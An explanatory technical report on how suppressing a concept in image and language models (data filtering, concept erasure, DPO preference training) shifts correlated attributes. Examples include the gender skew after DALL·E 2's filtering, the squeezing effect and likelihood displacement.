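# Correlated attribute amplification in models trained to suppress one concept

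## Suppressing a concept, and what can change along with it

OpenAI removed sexual and violent images from the training data of its image generator DALL·E 2 so that it would not generate such images. Models trained on the filtered data sometimes also generated fewer images of women and more of men than models trained on the full dataset.

Generative models, the systems that produce text, images and other media, often show unexpected side effects when their makers try to stop them from producing one thing. That thing is the target concept, such as nudity, toxic language or a trademarked cartoon character. Suppression is any change to a model's training data, weights, internal activity or output procedure that aims to make the target rarer. Spillover is whatever else changes as a result. Correlated attribute amplification is the kind of spillover in which a property statistically tied to the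 target becomes more common or more pronounced after suppression.

### How the models work

A generative model defines a probability distribution over possible outputs, and each output is a sample from it. If you generate a thousand pictures of a nurse, the share of each kind of picture roughly matches the probability the model assigns to it. Suppressing a concept means trying to push the probability of outputs that contain it towards zero.

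A language model builds its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one at random in those proportions, adds it to the text and computes a fresh distribution for the word after that. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

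P(w₁, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})

The network first gives each candidate token a raw score, which can be any number. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The probabilities therefore add up to one, so lowering one token's score raises the probability of every other token.

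Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the text of a huge corpus as probable as possible. Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that no term in this objective refers to the world. A model trained on a corpus in which professors are mostly men therefore continues "The professor said that" with "he", and the training procedure does not distinguish this pattern in the corpus from the fact that roses are flowers.

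Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. It is the inverse of the probability that the model gives to the text, corrected for length by taking the Nth root, where N is the number of tokens. Jurafsky and Martin's chapter *N-gram Language Models* gives an example using a language with three words, red, green and blue. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on the text "red red red red blue". A model that gives red 0.8 and the others 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the same text. Perplexity behaves like the number of equally likely options at each step, so lower is better. Two perplexities are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary, which a model and its edited copy normally do. If suppression raises the perplexity of one group's writing and leaves that of other text unchanged, the edited model gives less probability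 to the way that group writes.

Image generators mostly start from noise. In a diffusion model, as Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, describe it, training adds random noise to real pictures in many small steps until only noise remains, and the network learns to predict the noise. To generate a picture, the process runs the other way: it begins with pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. The prompt steers every step. A text encoder, which is a separate network, converts the prompt into vectors (lists of numbers), and these reach the picture through a mechanism called cross-attention:

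Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Each location in the unfinished picture supplies a query (a row of Q), and each token of the prompt supplies a key and a value (rows of K and V); d is the length of a key. The layer compares each location's query with every token's key, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and gives the location the weighted average of the values. For example, a location where a bench is forming gives high weight to "bench" and "wooden". The weights also control the picture's layout. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) copied them from one generation to another with an altered prompt, and the new picture kept the original layout.

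### Where suppression acts

Developers can intervene before training starts, for instance by running a classifier over scraped web pages and dropping the pages it flags as toxic. Jurafsky and Martin treat this as an ordinary part of preparing data, though they note that such classifiers often flag harmless text in minority dialects.

Further training can teach a trained model to refuse certain requests. A chatbot's fine-tuning data may pair a request for someone's social security number with a refusal, which the model learns to imitate. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question. If the question is how to embezzle money, one answer may be a refusal and the other may begin by describing fake expense reports. The algorithm then makes the refusal more likely and the other answer less likely.

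Engineers can also suppress a concept by changing the network's internal values directly. To stop an image generator from imitating Van Gogh, an engineer can look for the direction in the cross-attention values that corresponds to his style and subtract the component along it, without any training examples. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, trace much of the harm to related concepts back to this subtraction, because the direction also carries visual structure that other concepts depend on. *SHIFT* (2026) instead steers the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes while generating an image.

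A concept can also be suppressed during decoding, the procedure that turns the model's distribution into an output. A program can set the probability of a banned word to zero before each draw. Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, accepts a negative prompt, and each denoising step moves away from what that prompt describes. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) classes this as guidance during generation. Such methods usually have a setting for suppression strength. In one series of pictures from *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), increasing the strength reduces the greenery in a city park until little or none remains.

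*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) also lists screening finished images. Screening does not change the model, but the images that pass can be skewed in much the same way as filtered training data.

### What can happen to a correlated attribute

A correlated attribute is a property that appears with the target concept more often, or less often, than it would by chance. Suppose an image generator draws "a person outside a café" 1,000 times before its makers train it to suppress cigarettes. In these pictures, 120 of the 200 smokers (60%) wear a leather jacket, compared with 180 of the 800 non-smokers (22.5%), so leather jackets are correlated with cigarettes.

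In joint suppression, the attribute becomes rarer along with the target.

| Invented frequencies, per 1,000 pictures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarette | 200 | 0 |
| Leather jacket | 300 | 150 |

Part of that fall was bound to happen. *TILDE* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026) describes an ideal form of erasure in which only images of the target lose probability, and the harmless images share the freed probability in proportion to what they already had. In the café example, ideal erasure would give a thousand pictures that resemble the old non-smokers, with 225 in leather jackets. The drop from 300 to 225 is therefore the unavoidable shift. The further drop to 150 is excess spillover caused by the method.

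In amplification, the attribute instead becomes more frequent or more pronounced. In the original pictures, only 10 of the 200 smokers hold a phone, compared with 240 of the 800 others, so phones become more common as smokers disappear.

| Invented frequencies, per 1,000 pictures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarette | 200 | 0 |
| Phone in hand | 250 | 400 |

Perfect removal would have brought the number of phones to 300. The extra 100 may appear because the edited model still draws the raised hand and puts something else in it.

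The amplification of one attribute and the joint suppression of another are often the same change. When every output has exactly one of a set of attributes, the attributes' shares add up to one. For example, if every picture of a chief executive shows either a man or a woman, a smaller share of women means a larger share of men, and reporting both as separate effects counts one change twice. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* includes a simple example in which adding "man" to the negative prompt replaced the man in the picture with a woman.

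That arithmetic does not apply to attributes that can occur together. A person can wear a leather jacket and hold a phone, so a fall in one need not change the other. Behavioural traits constrain each other even less. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) pushed language models towards one of 24 traits at a time, then scored the others. Each trait had its own scale from 0 to 100, so all of them could rise together. Fine-tuning for cooperation made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests, by 0.84 on a standardised scale, although human psychology would predict the opposite. Across 237 successful runs, the other traits moved about a quarter as far as the targeted trait, in either direction. All but 21 of those runs raised the targeted trait, so the figure is only indirect evidence about suppression, but the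 runs that lowered it gave similar ratios.

In attribute leakage, a property that the prompt requests for the erased object appears on another object. This can happen when a prompt names more than one object. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, show an example from a model that had lost the concept of a bench. Given a prompt with a wooden bench and a bird, the model drew a wooden bird, and the cross-attention weights for "wooden" had moved from the bench's location to the bird. The next table gives a hypothetical example of attribute leakage for the prompt "a striped umbrella and a suitcase", after umbrellas have been suppressed.

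| Invented frequencies, per 1,000 pictures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Striped umbrella | 900 | 50 |
| Striped suitcase | 150 | 450 |

The "before" column includes 150 striped suitcases because image generators mix up attributes even when nobody has edited them, so only the increase above 150 is due to the suppression. The total number of striped objects fell from 1,050 to 500, so someone who counted only stripes would have recorded joint suppression, even though striped suitcases became more common.

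### General damage and persistent targets

Suppressing a concept can make a model worse at everything. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) tests a method that intervenes whenever its estimate of the target's presence passes a threshold. The model's outputs for harmless captions were scored by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones (lower is better). The score was 31.16 with the threshold at 45 and 52.05 with the threshold at 0. If suppressing nudity degrades pictures of pizzas and buses as much as pictures of people, correlation with nudity doesn't explain the decline. A similar problem occurs in language models, where Hunter and colleagues found characteristic changes, which they call drift, that appeared whichever trait they targeted.

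An image can also stay sharp but lose what the user asked for. According to *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026), a prompt for a nude woman at a sunny beach may, at high suppression strength, produce a generic scene of a clothed person at a beach, without the rest of the composition. This counts as spillover because the image is not corrupted and the loss affects prompts close to the target. *SHIFT* reports a similar trade-off, in which stronger intervention removes the target more reliably but also changes more of the rest of the picture. Because an average over all prompts can miss such local damage, George and colleagues want separate tests on harmless prompts close to the target.

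Sometimes the target concept remains after suppression. After "vehicle" was erased, the models that Saha and colleagues tested still drew a car when prompted for one. Since a car is a vehicle, the suppression had failed, whatever else it changed.

In text, it is harder to separate a suppressed concept from its correlated attributes. Suppose a language model is instructed not to mention the sea and fills its story with salt, gulls and tides. These details could be amplified correlated attributes, or they could be signs that the model is still writing about the sea. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) suggests the second reading. When instructed to avoid a concept, the models in its experiments almost entirely stopped naming it, but their text remained closer in meaning to the concept than text from comparison prompts in which the concept was absent. Which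 reading applies depends on how broadly the developer defined the target. The gulls are a correlated attribute if the target was only the word "sea", but part of the target if it was the sea as a subject.

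## How removing data shifts the frequency of correlated attributes

The most direct way to suppress a concept is to delete examples of it before training. The model then learns the attribute frequencies of the remaining data, which differ from those of the original data even if exactly the right examples are deleted.

### The unavoidable shift

Let c be the target concept and a an attribute. P(c) is the share of the data that contains the target, P(a) is the share that has the attribute, and P(a | c) is the attribute's share among examples of the target. Every example either contains the target or does not, so:

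P(a) = P(c) × P(a | c) + [1 − P(c)] × P(a | not c)

A perfect filter deletes every example of the target and nothing else, which leaves the attribute with a share of P(a | not c). Solving the equation for that term and subtracting P(a) gives the unavoidable shift:

P(a | not c) − P(a) = −[P(c) / (1 − P(c))] × [P(a | c) − P(a)]

The sign of the last bracket determines the direction of the shift. If the attribute is more common among examples of the target than in the data as a whole, the bracket is positive and the minus sign makes the shift negative, which is joint suppression. If the attribute is less common among those examples, the shift is positive, which is amplification. The first bracket is the odds of the target and sets the scale of the shift, so deleting a rare concept changes the frequency of most attributes very little.

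Suppose a dataset has a million photographs, of which 50,000 are sexual. Beds appear in 60,000 photographs, including 20,000 of the sexual ones. P(c) is then 0.05, P(a) is 0.06 and P(a | c) is 0.40, so removing the sexual photographs changes the share with beds by −(0.05 / 0.95) × 0.34, or about −0.018, from 6% to 4.2%. A direct count gives the same result, since 40,000 of the remaining 950,000 photographs show a bed. Snow appears in 30,000 photographs, none of them sexual. All 30,000 remain in the smaller dataset, so the share with snow rises from 3% to 3.16%.

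An attribute that appears only with the target disappears completely when the target is removed. The share of an attribute that never appears with the target rises the most, by a factor of 1 / (1 − P(c)), which is 1.053 in this example. Perfect removal of a rare concept therefore cannot cause a large amplification across a whole dataset, but it can within a narrow subject where that concept is common. If half of all photographs captioned "bedroom" were sexual, the factor for that subject would be 2.

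Developers can also reduce the weight of target examples without deleting them. If they multiply each one's weight by λ, a number between 0 and 1, and rescale the total, the same derivation gives:

shift = −[r / (1 − r)] × [P(a | c) − P(a)], where r = (1 − λ) × P(c)

Here r is the share of the total weight the developers removed. Setting λ to 0 gives the earlier formula. Setting it to 0.5 makes r equal to 0.025, and beds fall to 5.1% instead of 4.2%. The formula also applies to a model's outputs if the harmless outputs keep their proportions to each other, as they do in the ideal erasure George and colleagues describe.

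### Filters that make mistakes

A real filter misses some examples of the target and deletes some harmless ones. The attribute's new share then depends on what the filter deleted, whatever its makers meant it to delete:

P(a | kept) = P(a) × (1 − rₐ) / (1 − r)

In this version, r is the fraction of all examples that the filter removes, and rₐ is the fraction it removes among examples with the attribute.

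OpenAI illustrates the effect with a filter that removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats from a dataset of 100 photographs of each. This leaves 25 dogs and 50 cats. Dogs fall from half of the data to one third, so a model trained on it would probably draw more cats than dogs. Multiplying the training loss of every dog photograph by 2 restores the even split, because it has the same effect as showing each one twice. However, the model still learns about dogs from 25 photographs instead of 100, so the weighting doesn't recover the lost variety.

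Filtering can remove a larger fraction of one group than another because the target appears more often with that group, or because the filter wrongly deletes a larger share of the group's harmless examples. When the target is rare, these false positives can easily have the larger effect. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of pictures of women and men, and the target appears in 2% of the women's pictures and 1% of the men's. A perfect filter would reduce the women's share from 50% to 49.7%. A filter that catches every target but also deletes 8% of the harmless pictures of women and 3% of those of men would reduce it to 48.4%. About a sixth of that fall is unavoidable, and the rest is excess spillover.

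Image classifiers appear to treat women and men differently. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), which ran nudity detectors on generated portraits, cautions that such detectors tend to flag more images of women than of men as sexually suggestive. That alone does not prove that the detectors make more errors on images of women, because those images may be more sexualised. To find out, people have to check the flagged images.

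### The DALL·E 2 filter

In 2022 OpenAI described how it filtered the training data of DALL·E 2, hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. The company built classifiers for graphic violence and for sexual content, starting with a few hundred positive and negative examples of each. Human labellers then checked images the current classifier had flagged, which helped it flag fewer harmless ones. To find images the classifier missed, the team searched the dataset for images similar to known positives that it tended to misclassify.

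The company set the final thresholds to prioritise deleting every bad image over keeping every good one. It reasoned that teaching a model something new later would be much easier than making it forget. The filters deleted about 5% of the dataset, and most of the deleted images did not violate the content policy.

To test the filters, the company trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and the other on the filtered data. The filtered model generally produced less explicit or graphic content when prompted for it. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost only men.

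The team looked for the cause in the captions. The filters examined only the images, so the captions gave a separate measure of what had been removed. The frequency of "woman" had fallen by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. Since both words became rarer, men increased only as a share of the people in the data.

OpenAI offered two hypotheses. The original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, even if it had about as many of each. The classifiers may also have been biased by how the team built them or defined the categories. In this report's terms, the first would cause an unavoidable shift and the second would cause excess spillover. Caption counts cannot distinguish the two, since both lower the frequency of "woman". Checking a sample of the deleted images by hand could, but OpenAI published only the counts.

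### Why the CEO pictures changed so much

The changes in caption counts are too small to explain the shift in the CEO pictures. If "woman" and "man" began equally common, cuts of 14% and 6% would leave 86 captions with "woman" for every 94 with "man", a split of about 48 to 52. The unfiltered model already favoured men for this prompt, but even if 80% of its chief executives were men, the same cuts would raise that only to about 81%. OpenAI does not discuss this gap, so the possible explanations below are inferences.

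The caption counts are averages over the whole dataset, so the filter may have removed a much larger share of pictures of female executives than of women overall. But even if it kept every picture of a male executive, it would have to delete about 88% of the pictures of female executives for deletion alone to raise the share of men from 80% to 97%. That seems unlikely for a filter aimed at sex and violence when the pictures are business portraits.

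Other filters do vary by subject. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) studied a filter that keeps an image only if CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, rates the caption as a match. Captions containing "career" or "technology" passed more often when they also mentioned men than when they mentioned women. This supports the general idea, but the filter had a different purpose, and the variation can also go the other way. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) examined the Western women whose mentions harm filters removed from web text and found that their most common occupation was pornographic actor. A filter that concentrates on such material could remove very little text about female executives.

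Sampling could have enlarged a smaller difference. Image generators commonly use guidance, a procedure that pushes each picture towards a closer match with the prompt. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, write the distribution that guidance aims for as:

p(x) × p(y | x)ʷ, rescaled to add up to one

Here x is a picture, y is the prompt and w is the guidance scale, which the user sets. At w = 1, this is the model's ordinary distribution for the prompt. Higher values favour pictures that fit the prompt especially well. Kim and colleagues found that higher values also increased the majority group's share. In FLUX.2, a recent image generator, the gender imbalance grew with the scale.

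A simplified version of the formula shows which filter effects guidance would magnify. Assume that all pictures of men fit the prompt equally well, and likewise all pictures of women. Let R be the ratio of men to women in all pictures, and R_y the ratio in pictures for the prompt. Guidance then produces the ratio:

R_yʷ × R¹⁻ʷ

If a filter multiplies both ratios by k, the powers of k combine to k, so guidance does not amplify the filter's effect. If the filter multiplies only the ratio for the prompt by k, guidance turns that factor into kʷ. The table compares the two cases, starting with equal numbers of men and women overall and two men for every woman among chief executives.

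| Men among pictures of chief executives (invented starting ratios) | w = 1 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 67% | 89% |
| Same cut everywhere, 14% of women and 6% of men | 69% | 90% |
| Filter changes only the executives, from 2:1 to 3:1 | 75% | 96% |

Guidance can therefore turn a moderate change specific to one prompt into a nearly complete one, but a cut that is even across subjects stays small, so some variation by subject would still be necessary to explain the difference. OpenAI gives neither the guidance scale nor the number of pictures it examined, and it describes its first observations from the two models as anecdotal. Some of the difference may also be chance, since two training runs can differ on a single prompt for reasons unrelated to the filter.

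### Reweighting the data that remains

To correct the imbalance, OpenAI gave the surviving images different weights, as in the cat-and-dog example, but without choosing the categories by hand. The team trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each. Every image in the filtered dataset then received this weight:

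weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.8 of coming from the unfiltered data, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Images of that kind are four times as common in the unfiltered data, so counting each one four times restores their original frequency. In the cat-and-dog example, a classifier that recognised only the species would give dogs a weight of 1.5 and cats 0.75, so each dog would again count twice as much as each cat.

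The method needs a weak classifier. A very powerful one could learn the filter's exact rule and identify every deleted image, but those images are no longer in the filtered dataset to be weighted. It would score all the surviving images alike, since they appear in both datasets. If the filter had deleted 5% of the data, each survivor would receive a weight of 0.95, and equal weights would not correct the shift in frequencies. The team therefore used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of another network's internal values, on top of a small CLIP model. It could detect broad categories that had become rarer without identifying the individual images the filter would delete.

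After fine-tuning with these weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts that had revealed the problem. In the weighted caption counts, the fall in "woman" shrank from 14% to 1%, and the 6% fall in "man" became a 1% rise. The company's post swaps the two words when reporting these results, but its earlier figures show which result belongs to which word, and The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer* lists them correctly.

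Reweighting is meant to restore the proportions of the unfiltered data, so it reverses the unavoidable shift as well as the excess. It also restores the old imbalances, including the male majority among chief executives. OpenAI accepted this because its goal was a filtered model no more biased than the unfiltered one. The largest weights may go to the harmless images that most resemble the deleted ones. If pictures of swimwear were near the filter's boundary, for example, they would get more weight, which might make the model's pictures more suggestive. OpenAI did not report testing this.

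### Less aggressive filters

Another remedy is to delete fewer harmless images. Stability AI did this after releasing Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose training data it had filtered for adult content. *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (Stability AI, 2022) reports that the filter dramatically reduced the number of people in the dataset, so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Pictures of architecture, wildlife and landscapes improved, but the company had also made the dataset more varied, so the filter may not have caused the improvement. For version 2.1, the company used a less aggressive filter with fewer false positives and fine-tuned the model on the resulting data.

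According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company loosened the broad filters for sexual and violent images that it had used for DALL·E 2, and added narrower filters for important subcategories, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. Loosening the broad filters enlarged the training dataset and reduced the model's bias against generating women, who had been over-represented among the sexual images that the filters caught.

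The DALL·E 3 system card contains no figures for the share of women before and after the change. By default, DALL·E 3 tended to draw people who looked white, female and young, and OpenAI found this tendency similar to DALL·E 2's. A model can draw too many women overall and still draw too few female chief executives, so a single count over all prompts is a poor test of a filter.

### Filters for language models

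Most leading AI developers filter their training data for safety, according to Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Few publish enough detail for outsiders to repeat the filtering, as Stranisci and Hardmeier found when they surveyed 55 technical reports. They therefore ran seven filters of known types on samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. The results for four of the filters were:

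| Filter | Mentions of Western men removed | Mentions of Western women removed |
|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Toxicity classifier (FastText) | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% |
| Quality filter based on pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% |

The filters aimed at harmful text removed women at higher rates than men. The quality filters, which keep pages similar to a trusted collection, removed men at higher rates. They also removed far more text and changed the balance more. Before filtering, women accounted for 21.5% of mentions across all the people counted. Calculated from the published rates, the sexual word list would lower this to 21.2%, and the Reddit-based quality filter would raise it to 24.7%. A developer who used both could easily end up with a larger share of women than before, even though the harm filter alone would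 reduce it. The counts cover only people with entries in Wikidata, a public database, so they are weak evidence about women whom a page mentions without a name.

A follow-up audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), included words for gender and origin as well as names. It examined 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The sexual word list flagged 61.4% of the sentences that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. It flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged cisgender mentions slightly more often than transgender ones because it lacked vocabulary related to transgender people. The sample included only sentences that some filter had flagged, so these rates don't measure how much of each group's text would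 be removed from a complete dataset.

Two linguistics students judged a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged, which suggests many false positives. But the sample was chosen to include many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the error rate in ordinary data could be lower.

Filtering by quality also changes the mix of subjects, even when no one is trying to suppress a concept. *Organize the Web* (2025) describes quality filters as implicitly changing the mix of topics and formats. FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages, favours sites such as Britannica and Phys.org over general sites. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) links this to better results on exam-style questions and worse results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

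Rathi and Radford went beyond these data audits by training models after removing one subject. They removed medicine, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and measured the damage to biology, a neighbouring field. One method deleted whole documents about medicine. The other kept the documents but excluded the medical tokens from training by ignoring the model's errors on them. In one version, it also replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

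The size of the deleted unit matters because deleting a whole document about medicine usually also removes some ordinary biology. Researchers varied the share of filtered tokens from 3% to 50% in models with 521 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens consistently reduced the models' ability in biology less than filtering documents did.

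In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering reduced scores on medical licensing questions to about the level of guessing. Some spillover remained, since filtering also slightly lowered biology scores, but it had no effect on other sciences or on subjects outside science.

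## Where probability goes when an output is penalised

Developers can also take a trained model and penalise unwanted outputs to make them less likely. The freed probability must go to other outputs. Ideal erasure would divide it among them in proportion to their existing probabilities, but ordinary training gives most of it to the output that was already the most likely. It can also lower the probability of outputs that weren't penalised.

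### A single training step

Let z_j be the model's score for output j and p_j the probability that softmax computes from it. To penalise an output y, training lowers the logarithm of its probability:

log p_y = z_y − log(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + …)

If the score of y itself rises slightly, this quantity rises at a rate of 1 − p_y. If the score of another output j rises, it falls at a rate of p_j. A gradient step moves every score in the direction that lowers log p_y, by an amount proportional to these rates. With a step size of η, the changes are:

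- the score of y falls by η(1 − p_y)
- the score of every other output j rises by ηp_j

When an output is penalised, the scores of the other outputs rise, and they rise more for outputs that are already likely. Softmax exponentiates these differences, so the likely outputs gain probability relative to the less likely ones, whereas an equal rise would keep their proportions the same.

Suppose outputs A, B, C and D have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and one step with η = 1 penalises B. A's score rises by 0.50, B's falls by 0.70, C's rises by 0.15 and D's rises by 0.05. Multiplying each probability by e to the power of the change in its score gives 0.824, 0.149, 0.174 and 0.053. Dividing these by their sum, 1.20, gives the new probabilities. The table compares them with proportional sharing and with a step that penalises D instead.

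| Output | Before | B penalised | Same cut to B, shared in proportion | D penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

When the step penalises B, A gains slightly more probability than B loses, because C and D also fall a little (C from 0.150 to 0.145). When it penalises D, more than half of A's gain comes from B and C.

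For very small steps, an output j other than y gains probability only if:

p_j > (p₁² + p₂² + …) − p_y

The threshold is highest when the penalised output is already unlikely and the model concentrates its probability on a few outputs, which makes the sum of squares large. In the example, the threshold is 0.315 when D is penalised, so only A can gain. It is 0.065 when B is penalised, so a tiny step would raise C, but a step with η = 1 lowers it.

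### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024). They proved that in a simple softmax classifier, the penalised output always loses probability and the most likely of the other outputs always gains it. In their simulation with 50 classes, penalising the most likely class moved its probability to the next most likely few. Penalising a class with a probability of about 0.00001 sharply raised the probability of the most likely class and lowered that of all the others, including some that had been fairly likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduced these cases without a neural network or any text, so the effect does not depend on a model's size or architecture.

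Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in language models by fine-tuning Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used 5,000 pairs of answers from each of two preference datasets. The models first learned to imitate the preferred answer in each pair, then trained on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which penalises the rejected answer. For 500 of the prompts, the researchers also tracked answers that were not in the training data, such as paraphrases and random English sentences.

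During DPO, almost all the tracked answers became less likely, and eventually the preferred ones did too. To find where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland added up the log-probabilities of the most likely token at each position in each preferred answer. This total rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes through the data). The most likely tokens do not necessarily form a good answer, and they suggest that squeezing may explain why models trained with DPO sometimes repeat phrases.

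The decline was faster in models that had been trained longer to imitate the preferred answers, since this training made them more confident and the rejected answers less likely. The proposed remedy is to train the model to imitate the rejected answers too before running DPO, so that the penalty falls on answers that are no longer improbable. Before DPO, a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way lost to the standard version slightly more often than it won. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude.

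### When the preferred answer also loses

DPO comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which replaced a more complicated reinforcement learning procedure with a single loss. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is:

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

Here π is the probability under the model in training, and π_ref is the probability under a fixed reference copy, usually the model before DPO. The function σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ) converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference copy.

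The loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers. If the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 2 and the rejected answer's falls by 5, the gap widens by 3. With β = 0.1, the loss improves from 0.69 to 0.55, even though the preferred answer has less than a seventh of its original probability.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Earlier work had attributed it to limited model capacity, interference between training examples or the length of answers. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement.

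| Model | Preferred and rejected token | Probability of the preferred token | Opposite tokens that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None notable |

The figures are averages over ten runs and show the largest fall during training. In the last row, the probability moved to other ways of writing "yes", such as the lower-case form. Razin and colleagues call such displacement benign, and call it catastrophic when the probability moves to much worse answers. In all the catastrophic cases in the table, the preferred and rejected tokens have similar meanings.

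Squeezing cannot explain these single-token results. When both tokens follow the same prompt, the softmax total cancels out of the difference between their log-probabilities, so the loss directly changes only their two scores, raising the preferred token's and lowering the rejected token's. Other tokens' scores change indirectly, because the model computes every token's score by comparing the same hidden vector, which summarises the text so far, with a fixed-length vector for that token. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, which raises the score of any token whose own vector points in that direction.

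In a simplified example, the vectors have only one dimension, which measures agreement, with "Never" at −3, "No" at −2 and "Yes" at +2. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives +1, so training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden vector one unit towards agreement. The score of "Never" changes by −3, that of "No" by −2 and that of "Yes" by +2. "No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains on both. Real vectors have many dimensions, and training also adjusts the token vectors, which helps "No" directly. The example still shows how subtracting one answer from a similar one can cancel what they share and leave a direction that favours the opposite answer.

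For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity). If H⁺ is the sum of the hidden vectors that the model computes while reading the preferred answer, and H⁻ is the sum for the rejected one, then:

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

A higher score means the model represents the two answers in a pair more similarly, and it predicts more displacement. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, and ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by severity of displacement. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

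### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests. A separate model classified the answers as refusals or not, and a refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. If both answers were the same type, a reward model, which scores the quality of answers, chose between them.

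After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The training had no competing goal, such as helpfulness, that could explain the decline.

In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so the training usually penalised one refusal in favour of a similar one. This resembles the case of "No" and "Never". However, training only on pairs of two non-refusals also reduced the refusal rate.

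When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, DPO raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the rates fell again when more pairs were kept. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred answer also prevented the decline, though it raised refusals less than filtering did. Training on a different set of answers, taken from a variety of models and rated by humans, caused no displacement.

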